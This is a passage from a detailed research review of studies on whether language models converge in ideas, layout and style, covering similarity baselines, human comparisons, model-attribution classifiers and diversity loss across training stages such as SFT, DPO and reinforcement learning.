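The weaver metaphor is too rare in either set to count as a second main cluster. But this correction hardly makes the models look more original, since nine in ten of the original answers used the river metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated on the river, but they object to the two-cluster description because it leaves out the many rarer metaphors that models produce without special prompting.

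They also found that time was an unusually favourable example for the original argument. Of twelve topics they had fixed in advance, time produced the most similar answers within each model. In a sample of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea about time accounted for 68% of answers, compared with 23% for the most common idea about nature.

### Choosing a baseline

Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which typically have a similarity of only about 0.11. That baseline is very easy to beat, because answers to different prompts, such as a joke and an essay on global warming, can have almost nothing in common. We should expect much more overlap between answers to the same question, since any two sensible answers about a basil plant will mention leaves, water and light.

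Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs among the original models' answers in two ways. First, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned every answer one core idea. Second, for 50 prompts, they grouped answers by their embeddings, which is partly circular because the similarity scores come from the same embeddings. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.70 with the first method and 0.72 with the second.

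| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| Different groups, according to the embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs in the original study | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. A pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, the original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so the prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

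This remaining gap is weaker evidence about different models because part of it may come from similarity among each model's own answers. The original pairs in the table are answers from the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from the pooled answers of 43 models.

The finding about eight models also needs a baseline. If no two models ever gave similar answers, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. At the other extreme, if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, those 50 would be like a random draw from all 1,250, and the expected number of models would be

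$$25\left(1-\frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\right) \approx 21.9$$

The fraction, about 12.5%, is the chance that a random draw of 50 answers includes none from a particular model. Schaeffer and colleagues derive this figure as a rough guide. Eight is well above one but far below 22, and no one has measured the equivalent number for 25 writers who really differ.

### Comparing models with people

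People repeat one another too, and the comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) introduced the study by suggesting that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses. Jiang and colleagues had people rate the models' answers but collected no human answers to the prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but left the submissions out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

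In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared model answers with human answers from a later release of the OpenAssistant data. About three volunteers had answered each of the prompts they used. They gave 390 of these prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 open models and collected 50 answers per model. Average similarity was 0.857 for answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.657 for answers from different people.

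Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst. Some small models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which also made their answers look more varied.

This is more direct evidence of a hivemind than either earlier comparison. The human baseline for similarity may even be too high, because LAION asked its volunteers for a consistent style, and any who pasted in ChatGPT's text would have made the answers more alike.

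Length is a bigger problem, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the volunteers' only 585, and two long answers have more room to cover the same points. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, a single model's answers were still much more alike than different people's. They didn't repeat this check on answers from different models, though that is the fairer comparison with answers from different people. They also used no commercial models and none of the Infinity-Chat prompts, so their human baseline can't settle the dispute over the original figures.

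### Rewording the prompt, and the authors' revision

Jiang and colleagues also tested min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that its inventors claim makes answers more varied. The last row of the table of same-prompt pairs shows the results. Most answers stayed similar, so Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers needed to address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out others. Schaeffer had also co-written an earlier reanalysis, which found no evidence in the inventors' own human ratings that min-p increases diversity.

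They also tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on the same 15 models and all twelve topics. The most effective version began by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the participation ratio, a measure of how widely the pooled answers spread, from 13.8 to 44.8.

The effect on ideas was less clear. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers also didn't test whether the new metaphors were good. Rewording clearly raised measured diversity, but some of the gain may come from the same ideas being phrased differently.

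Jiang and colleagues' closest thing to a reply is a revised version of their paper, released on 6 October 2026, a week after the critique. They now describe two prominent regions in the chart, with the river dominant and the weaver secondary. They also acknowledge that answers to different prompts aren't a matched baseline for answers to the same prompt, and call methods that need no retraining an important part of the solution. These changes concede much of the criticism, but the revised paper still reports a pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the effect is real.

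### Three years of releases

If assistants increasingly learn from one another, their answers should become more alike over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested for this trend in 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that involves thinking of original uses for ordinary objects such as a shoe. Each model answered each prompt once.

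The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers divided in order into nine groups of three. Within each group they measured the distance between two models' answers, defined as one minus their embedding similarity, and averaged it over the prompts. They compared only models from different families, meaning models from different companies, and fitted a straight line:

$$\bar{d}_{ij} = \alpha + \beta b_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

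Here $\bar{d}_{ij}$ is the average distance between models i and j, $b_{ij}$ is their release group, numbered from 1 to 9, and ε is the variation the line doesn't explain. The slope β is the average change in distance from one group to the next, so a negative slope means the companies' models are becoming more alike.

A company that released many models would have too much influence on this line. To prevent that, the researchers used family-balanced resampling:

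1. For every release group, pick one model at random from each family in it.
2. Calculate the distances between the chosen models within each group.
3. Fit the line and record its slope.
4. Repeat the process 1,000 times and take the median slope.

| Prompts | Distance in the earliest group | Distance in the latest group | Slope per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
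| Infinity-Chat | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

All 1,000 slopes were negative for both sets of prompts, so the trend doesn't depend on which model represents each company. But the resampling reused the same prompts and single answers, so it can't show whether other prompts would give the same result. The fitted change over the whole period is about 0.11 for the Alternate Uses Task but only 0.013 for Infinity-Chat, which is small even if real.

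Changes in the form of the answers could also have contributed to the trend. Patel and colleagues turned each model's full set of uses for an object into one embedding. If newer models list more uses, their lists will overlap more, even if each contains something unusual. The researchers name response length among the factors that still need checking. They also couldn't account for distillation or shared training data. Synthetic demonstrations that spread the same ideas would produce a trend like this, but so would companies training on more of the same web pages.

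### What this means for layout

None of these researchers counted headings, lists or closing summaries, and embedding similarity is a poor guide to layout. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that embeddings capture little of a model's style. When two answers responded to different prompts, their median similarity was 0.111 if the same model wrote both and 0.109 if different models did. The gap would be larger if style had much effect. Style might matter more when two answers share a topic, but Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't test this without human answers.

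Many of the Infinity-Chat prompts would be poor tests of layout, because a request for a tweet, a title or a single paragraph largely determines the form of the answer. The basil question would be a better test, because a model can answer it equally well with or without a list.

The models mostly agreed on the river as a metaphor for time, but the form of their answers, one metaphor or several, differed by company. Of the 750 new answers about time, 132 offered several metaphors, often with an introduction such as "here are a few metaphors, depending on the mood". Three of the four Google models did this in more than 80% of their answers, while the five OpenAI models never did.

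The menus also contained most of the rarer ideas. Of the 37 things the answers compared time to, 26 appeared only in menus. Among answers with a single metaphor, the share that used the river rose to 85%. In this case, the models that offered menus gave users more variety.

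## Do different models share one layout? A comparison on 25 measures

Patel and colleagues suggested measuring how answers are organised as well as their embedding similarity. Qiu and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in November 2026. They compared pairs of answers on 25 measures, grouped into five "dimensions".

| Dimension | What it covers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What the answers say | Embedding similarity, matching sentences, shared phrases |
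| Lexical | Vocabulary | Variety of words, how common they are |
| Syntactic | Grammar | Shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech |
| Structural | Organisation | Length, paragraphs, headers, lists |
| Stylistic and presentational | Manner and emphasis | Readability, emotion, punctuation, bold text, stock openings and closings |

The researchers recorded whether each answer had each of several features, namely lists, headers, bold or italic text, openings and closings. Two answers have a distance of 0 on one of these measures if they agree and 1 if they don't, so the average distance is the share of pairs that disagree. Separate measures count how many list items or emphasised phrases an answer has per 100 words.

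Stock openings are phrases such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question", and stock closings are phrases such as "I hope this helps". A language model labelled these, with instructions to ignore openings and endings with real content, so closing summaries don't count and restated questions probably don't either. The study is a good test of whether models share headings and lists, but not of whether they share the rest of the familiar pattern.

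### Which differences people notice

Qiu and colleagues first checked which measures match human judgment. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, with three ratings for each pair. They rated overall similarity on a scale from 1 to 5, then a day later rated the same pairs separately for meaning and form.

Overall similarity correlated more strongly with meaning (0.714, with form held constant) than with form (0.326, with meaning held constant).

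The researchers then correlated each measure with the ratings of form, and with embedding similarity in a larger set of 500 pairs. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings of form | Correlation with embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a list | 0.590 | 0.139 |
| List items per 100 words | 0.548 | 0.177 |
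| Length | 0.412 | 0.075 |
| Whether there is a header | 0.389 | −0.020 |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Stock closing | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| Stock opening | −0.007 | −0.036 |

The best single predictor of how similar people found two answers' form was whether both used a list. Embedding similarity reflected paragraphing, but it barely reflected lists and did not reflect headers. This confirms that the embedding scores behind the Artificial Hivemind dispute are poor evidence about layout.

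Stock openings and closings had almost no relation to the ratings. Annotators may have overlooked a "Sure!" or thought it too minor to matter. Few of the original pairs differed in headers, bullet points, openings or closings, so the researchers edited some to create more variety. The correlations therefore show what people notice when these features vary, but not how often they vary in practice.

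A small extra test suggests that a shared layout can make answers seem more alike than their content warrants. The researchers edited three pairs of answers with little common meaning, giving every answer headers, bullet points, emphasised text, and a stock opening and closing. Annotators rated these pairs lower for similarity of meaning than ordinary pairs with little in common (1.75 to 2.50, compared with an average of 2.62), but no lower for overall similarity (2.13 to 2.63, compared with an average of 2.13). Three pairs are too few to measure the effect, but a shared layout could lead users to overestimate how much assistants agree.

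### Eighteen models and 279 prompts

For the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues chose 300 Infinity-Chat prompts from six categories, such as brainstorming and information-seeking. They removed requests for a particular style or format, such as "write in bullet points", because following the same request would have made the models' answers look alike. After they discarded refusals, unfinished answers and other faulty output, 279 prompts had at least 30 usable answers from every model.

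Fifteen of the 18 models were open-weight releases, one for each year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. The other three were lightweight models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. Ten of the 18 date from 2024 or 2025, so the averages across all the models don't describe only the newest assistants.

The researchers calculated three average distances for each measure:

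- **D_intra:** between answers from the same model to the same prompt.
- **D_inter:** between answers from different models to the same prompt.
- **D_random:** between random answers, from 10,000 pairs drawn across all prompts and models.

They combined these into a score for how similar different models are:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

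If N is 1, another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model. If N is 0, it is no closer than a random answer to a random prompt. For list use and header use, the calculations are

$$N_{\text{list}} = \frac{0.368 - 0.161}{0.368 - 0.072} = \frac{0.207}{0.296} \approx 0.70$$

$$N_{\text{header}} = \frac{0.507 - 0.404}{0.507 - 0.080} = \frac{0.103}{0.427} \approx 0.24$$

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
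|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| List use | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Bold or italic text | 0.073 | 0.235 | 0.327 | 0.364 |
| Header use | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Answers from different models matched on whether to use a list in 84% of pairs, compared with 93% for pairs from the same model and 63% for random pairs, so different models evidently use lists for many of the same prompts. On headers, answers from different models matched in only 60% of pairs, not far above the 49% for random pairs, while answers from the same model matched in 92%. Whether an answer has headers depends much more on the model than on the question. The same is true of stock openings and closings, for which answers from different models were hardly more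 alike than random pairs.

The raw distances also count against the strict claim that assistants share one layout whatever the question. If they did, even random pairs would nearly always agree, but they disagreed about lists 37% of the time and about headers half the time. N alone couldn't have ruled this out, because if every answer contained a list, all three distances would be zero and N would be undefined. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank the measures, and they report the raw distances alongside it.

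The random pairs also show roughly how common each feature is. If a share p of answers has a feature, two random answers differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. The distance of 0.507 for headers is within sampling error of that maximum, so about half of the answers had headers. The distance for lists fits a share of either 24% or 76%. The higher share is more likely, because answers long enough for headers usually have lists too. The models therefore probably share a strong preference for lists, though not on every prompt.

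Each model also kept to its own layout very consistently, even at a temperature of 1. A model that simply imitated mixed demonstrations would reproduce the mixture, so either the demonstrations already tied the layout closely to the question, or later training narrowed the choice. The sampling settings probably contributed too. The researchers used a top-p of 0.9, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, so a layout that a model would otherwise choose 8% of the time could disappear.

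The semantic measures also differ from one another. The models made similar points in different words, so N was 0.805 for a measure that matches each sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other, but only 0.341 for BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Qiu and colleagues looked for a trend by comparing the five open-weight families with one another in each of the three years. The table gives the percentage change in the average distance between models, so a negative figure means the models became more alike.

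| Measure | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| List use | −39.8% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| List items per 100 words | −21.1% |
| Header use | +8.0% (no clear change) |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening | +85.1% |
| Stock closing | +169.0% |

Model families from different companies became more alike in their use of lists and paragraphs, but less alike in length, vocabulary, and stock openings and closings. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 of the 25 measures and grew on 14 of them, so the models didn't converge on a single style.

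Each model's own answers mostly became more alike. The distance between them changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of those. On some measures, variation within models and variation between models moved in opposite directions. For example, answers from the same model differed less in how common their words were in 2026 than in 2024, while answers from different models differed more.

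Embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, in line with the trend Patel and colleagues found. But distance on the sentence-matching measure rose by 9.6%, so the individual sentences had less in common.

Newer models may have converged on lists because they agree better about which questions call for one, or because they all use lists so often that they rarely differ. Only the second would bring assistants closer to one layout for every question, and a fall in distance can't show which happened.

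With only five models a year, one family can have a large effect. If four models never used a stock closing and the fifth always did, four of the ten possible pairs would disagree, giving a distance of 0.4. If the fifth then stopped using one, the distance would fall to zero. The researchers tested whether the changes would hold for other prompts, but not for other families, so the 169% rise for closings may come from one or two companies' decisions. Model size and architecture also changed between releases, and the researchers don't attribute the trends to any single cause.

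### Recognising a model by its answers

If assistants shared one layout and manner, it would be hard to tell which of them wrote an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to do this. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five commercial assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), fine-tuned a text embedding model on 10,000 from each to identify the source, and tested it on the rest. They did the same with four small open models. To find out which features distinguished the models, they also trained classifiers on altered versions of the answers.

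| What the classifier saw | Five commercial assistants | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Words in random order, without formatting or punctuation | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% |
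| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

For the formatting test, Sun and colleagues replaced the ordinary text with "xxx" and kept only marks for headers, lists, bold, italics and code. The classifier could still identify which commercial assistant wrote an answer nearly three quarters of the time, so the assistants do not all lay out their answers in the same way. For example, Claude gave many answers without headers or bold text, while ChatGPT often put the key point of each numbered item in bold.

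When the researchers asked the open models for plain text, without lists or bold, the classifier still identified which model wrote 91.4% of the answers. For the commercial assistants, the first token of each answer was enough for around 50% accuracy. ChatGPT tended to begin with "Certainly", while Claude often referred back to the prompt with phrases such as "Based on the text".

The paraphrasing results are harder to interpret because a paraphrase may keep the original's lists and headings. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of wording and layout together. They collected answers from eight model families to 799 prompts, about half of them from Infinity-Chat. Guessing the family at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

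| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All features of the original answers | 81.4% |
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition only | 52.4% |
| All features, after a full paraphrase | 71.9% |
| All features, after removing formatting, punctuation, capitals, and words at the start and end | 67.0% |
| All features, after both changes | 55.9% |

Removing the layout from the paraphrased answers lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, so the paraphrases had kept some of the original form. But more than half of the answers were still recognisable after both paraphrasing and removing the layout, which means the models' answers also differed in content.

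Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It identified 95.3% of answers that gave advice or an argument but only 35.9% of rewritten passages. A rewriting task determines most of an answer's content and structure, which leaves less to the model.

### Similar lists from recognisable models

Several of these models seem to use lists for the same prompts, yet a classifier can tell models apart with high accuracy. These findings are compatible because Qiu and colleagues measured how often models agree on one feature at a time, while a classifier can combine every feature on which they differ.

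Suppose two assistants both answer the basil question with a bulleted list. One begins with "Certainly!", puts each cause in bold and ends by offering more help. The other uses no bold, starts with the first cause and stops after the last. They match on list use, but a classifier could tell them apart by the opening, the bold text or the closing offer alone.

Even unreliable clues are enough if there are many of them. Imagine 11 features, each of which points to the right one of two models 70% of the time, independently of the others. A classifier that goes with the majority would be right with probability

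$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{11-k} \approx 0.92$$

Real features aren't independent. An answer with headers is also likely to have bold text, so each feature adds less than this. But an answer of several hundred words contains far more than 11 clues.

People don't judge layout the way classifiers do, and the human ratings in Qiu and colleagues' study suggest why assistants can seem alike despite their differences. List use had the strongest link to how people judged form, and models match each other more closely on it than on any other yes-or-no layout feature. Stock openings and closings, which differ most between models, hardly affected the ratings. Readers are still likely to notice some differences. Header use also affected the ratings, and it varies widely between models. Answers to the same prompt differ in length by an average of about 1,500 characters between models,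 compared with about 500 between answers from the same model.

### Shared demonstrations and shared style

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on the Llama assistant's answers and the other on the Gemma assistant's. The classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

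In this experiment, the demonstrations mattered much more than the base model. A shared set of demonstrations can make two companies' models nearly indistinguishable, which supports half of the claim under test. The other half is that today's assistants learned from a common template. Their recognisable styles are evidence against a single common source but don't rule one out, because preference optimization or later fine-tuning could have added new differences. Qiu and colleagues found that many model-specific habits become pronounced during SFT and that later stages strengthen some and weaken others.

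Sun and colleagues also trained the classifier with one assistant left out at a time, then had it assign the missing assistant's answers to one of the others. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and most of Claude's and Gemini's too. This might be because the other companies' models had learned from ChatGPT's answers. But the classifier had to pick one of the assistants it was trained on, and ChatGPT's style may simply have been the least unusual.

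### Larger and newer models

Qiu and colleagues used small or lightweight models because they needed dozens of answers to each prompt, and they warn that larger commercial systems may behave differently. They also switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it. Their prompts were all in English and open-ended, so the results don't cover other languages or questions with one right answer. Because the researchers removed formatting requests, the distances show the layouts that models use by default, not the ones they use when a user asks for something else.

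Evidence on the largest models comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave five models single texts by 34 models from 11 companies and asked which model had written each one, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 97.5% to 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the leading companies' models clearly still have distinct styles. However, the texts were stories, news articles and op-eds, so the clues were more often in wording and punctuation than in headings and lists. For instance, the identifying models noted that Claude puts spaces around its dashes and that GPT models leave out the comma before "and" in a list.

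For the other eight companies, however, even the best of the three named the right one only 35% of the time. All three attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI's GPT models. Desai and colleagues point out that these attributions are consistent with public reports of distillation. Anthropic has accused the developers of Kimi and GLM of distilling Claude, and Elon Musk testified that his company xAI, which makes Grok, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

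A model that doesn't recognise a style may simply fall back on a famous name, and Desai and colleagues think this accounts for most of the open models' texts that were misattributed to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 seem to be exceptions. The identifying models found Claude's dry wit and other particular habits in these two models' texts far more often than in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had also correctly named Kimi's developer for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by K2.6, the two releases before K3.

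If distillation is the cause, assistants will probably form a few groups, each resembling its teacher, rather than all sharing one style. Average distances could miss this pattern, because models can move closer within a group while the groups stay apart.

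## Which stage of training produces the layout? OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and base models

To find out when in training an assistant acquired its habits, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at the end of each stage. Most companies keep theirs private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Outsiders can ask these models the same question before SFT, after SFT, after DPO and after a last stage of reinforcement learning. That last stage mostly uses verifiable rewards, which the model earns when a program confirms its answer, for instance by checking a sum or running code.

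If the familiar layout comes from pretraining text, the base model should already have it. If it comes from demonstrations, it should first appear at SFT, and if it comes from preferences, it should appear later.

### Two pipelines compared

Qiu and colleagues gave the prompts from their 25-measure comparison to every checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They measured the distance between the two models at matching stages, such as between their SFT checkpoints. The analysis covers the 263 prompts that had enough usable answers from every checkpoint.

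| Measure | Difference between the two models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.252, then 0.172, then 0.164 |
| List items per 100 words | Smaller by the end than after SFT |
| Header use | Larger by the end than after SFT |
| Stock openings and closings | Larger by the end than after SFT |
| Variety of vocabulary | Larger after DPO, then smaller |

Many of the differences in form became pronounced at SFT, and later stages strengthened some and weakened others. Demonstrations do seem to give a model its conventions, but here they gave two models different ones, which fits poorly with the idea of one common template. The two models became more similar in how densely they used lists only after SFT, when they had finished learning from demonstrations.

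It may seem odd that the same later stages could increase disagreement about headers and reduce it about lists. A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that, for a given prompt, one model uses headers in a share p of its answers and the other in a share q. The chance that an answer from one disagrees with an answer from the other is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = (p-q)^2 + \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2}$$

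The first term on the right is the gap between the two models' tendencies. The second is how often two responses from the same model differ, averaged over the two models. Training can change either term.

| Share of answers with headers | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|
| 20% in both models | 32% |
| 90% in one model, 20% in the other | 74% |
| 90% in both models | 18% |

The two models agree more when training pushes both towards a feature and less when it pushes only one, even though neither model becomes less predictable.

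An equivalent relation holds for embedding distance, with the gap between the models' average embeddings replacing the gap between p and q. The fall from 0.252 to 0.164 therefore doesn't prove that the two models became more similar to each other, because each may just have become more repetitive.

These findings all rest on one pair of models, both built by the same institute. The training stages also aren't fully distinct. Olmo 3 Instruct went through two rounds of SFT because it started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Olmo's developers also used answers from Qwen3 32B as the preferred ones in DPO pairs, so DPO can pass on a teacher model's layout too, and a change at that stage doesn't necessarily reflect anyone's taste.

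### Why base models are hard to compare

Comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint would be the most informative, but it is the least reliable comparison. Qiu and colleagues put three example exchanges before each prompt to get answers from the base models. The base models might copy the layout of these examples, as base models did with URIAL's exemplars.

The researchers therefore tried two versions of the examples, one with lists and bold text and one without formatting marks. In one example, about a film title and its literal opposite, the versions differed only in whether asterisks made the labels bold. How often a base model uses lists in such a test depends partly on which version is in the prompt. The researchers treated the base models as a reference and drew their conclusions from the later checkpoints, which all received the prompts in the same way.

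Base models also produce more unusable text. A filter removed answers that were off topic, unfinished or mixed with stray data.

| Model | Answers removed |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base, plain examples | 23.9% |
| Olmo 3 base, formatted examples | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3's base), plain examples | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, formatted examples | 9.0% |
| Either finished assistant | Under 2% |

Formatted examples more than halved the failures for Olmo and almost halved them for Llama. Perhaps the formatting gives a base model clearer signs of where an answer begins and ends. Excluding the failed answers could favour certain layouts among those that remain.

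### How the demonstrations change the result

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies three versions of Olmo 3 7B trained from the same base model. Think learned from two teacher models, and Instruct learned from a broader set of answers. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested opinions. They measured the diversity of each model's answers by the embedding distance between them, and expressed changes in diversity as percentages of the base model's.

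| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came at SFT, which left little for DPO to remove, while a large part of Instruct's loss came at DPO. The stage at which the loss occurs therefore depends on what the model learned from in the previous stage.

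Instruct's SFT began with the already narrowed Think checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The method was the same but the demonstrations were different, which is good evidence that the content of the demonstrations matters, although retraining a narrowed model might restore some variety regardless of the data.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of teachers and advise developers to use several. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of that number, because Think's demonstrations were mostly maths and code, while Instruct's included everyday chat and tool use. Instruct may also have learned from fewer teachers than they list, since the Olmo team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

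Think and Instruct ended up with almost the same level of diversity despite their different routes. The researchers conclude that training data determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up. If layout behaves the same way, varied demonstrations alone wouldn't keep an assistant's layouts varied, because DPO would narrow them afterwards.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because RL-Zero's rewards mostly concerned tasks such as maths, code and following exact instructions, while the reward in RLHF depends on what people like. The RL-Zero models were also much weaker assistants, solving 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

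Some of the base model's variety consisted of mistakes. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of exact instructions, but less than 10% remained on one of the programming tests. The narrower range on that programming test came mostly from losing wrong answers, which is not a drawback.

They also checked whether Think's answers were less varied because it reasons before answering. Forcing it to skip the reasoning made it less accurate but brought back almost none of the variety, which suggests that the narrowing was in the model's parameters.

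These results help explain the embedding distances between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which, like Instruct's diversity, fell a lot at DPO and only slightly afterwards. Part of the apparent convergence between the two models is therefore probably repetition within each. But Karouzos and colleagues didn't count lists or headers, so their evidence on layout is indirect.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tracks a writing habit across training stages in a wider set of models. It counts a Mandarin construction that rejects one idea and puts another in its place. Five commercial assistants used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human comparison set. Across 12 checkpoints from five open families, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, both SFT and preference optimization tended to make it more frequent, though most of these checkpoints still used it less than the commercial assistants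 did. This construction is wording rather than layout, but the results suggest that a habit can begin at one stage of training and grow at the next.

### The argument from context

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that it is a mistake to look for a training stage that produces the layout. On this account, assistants use so many lists because people ask them for explanations, and explanatory writing is full of lists anyway.

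The study counts 24 features in the output of 13 models. Three concern layout (headers, bullet points and numbered lists), and the rest are punctuation marks, stock phrases, sentence openings and signs of tone. For each feature f, Mahapatra divides its frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a large sample of training text:

$$AR_M(f) = \frac{P_M(f)}{P_C(f)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the feature is as common in the model's output as in the training text. Averaged over the 13 models, the ratio was 169 for headers, 31 for bullet points, 19 for numbered lists and 0.03 for semicolons.

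Context can produce large ratios without any change in the model's habits. Suppose that 5% of the training text is explanatory, and that lists appear in 40% of explanatory documents but only 1% of the others. The share of all documents with a list is then

$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0295$$

or about 3%. A model that imitated every kind of document perfectly, and received only requests for explanations, would use a list in 40% of its answers. Its ratio would be nearly 14.

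Mahapatra adds that one list item makes another likely. If a model starts a list at one line in ten and continues an existing list nine times out of ten, half of its lines will eventually be list items. But people's lists continue in much the same way, so this effect can't raise the ratio on its own. It can only magnify an increase in how often lists begin.

The argument from context is a good reason not to read a high ratio as the effect of training, and it also applies to Mahapatra's own figures. All 15 prompts ask for explanatory essays, on subjects such as remote work and climate change, while the comparison text is a general mixture of documents, so the ratios can't show how much of the excess comes from the request and how much from the model. Essays that people wrote on the same subjects would be a better baseline.

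The semicolon result illustrates the problem. The main comparison text, the Pile, includes a large amount of computer code, which uses many semicolons, so an essay by a person would also seem to have too few.

Context alone also can't explain why header use varied so much between the 18 models that Qiu and colleagues compared on the same prompts. It better explains list use, which was mostly similar across those models.

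### Does assistant training make no difference?

Mahapatra goes further and claims that assistant training doesn't cause the "AI voice" and can't fix it. The claim is based on four pairs of base and tuned models. The table gives the average ratio over the 24 features.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
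| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

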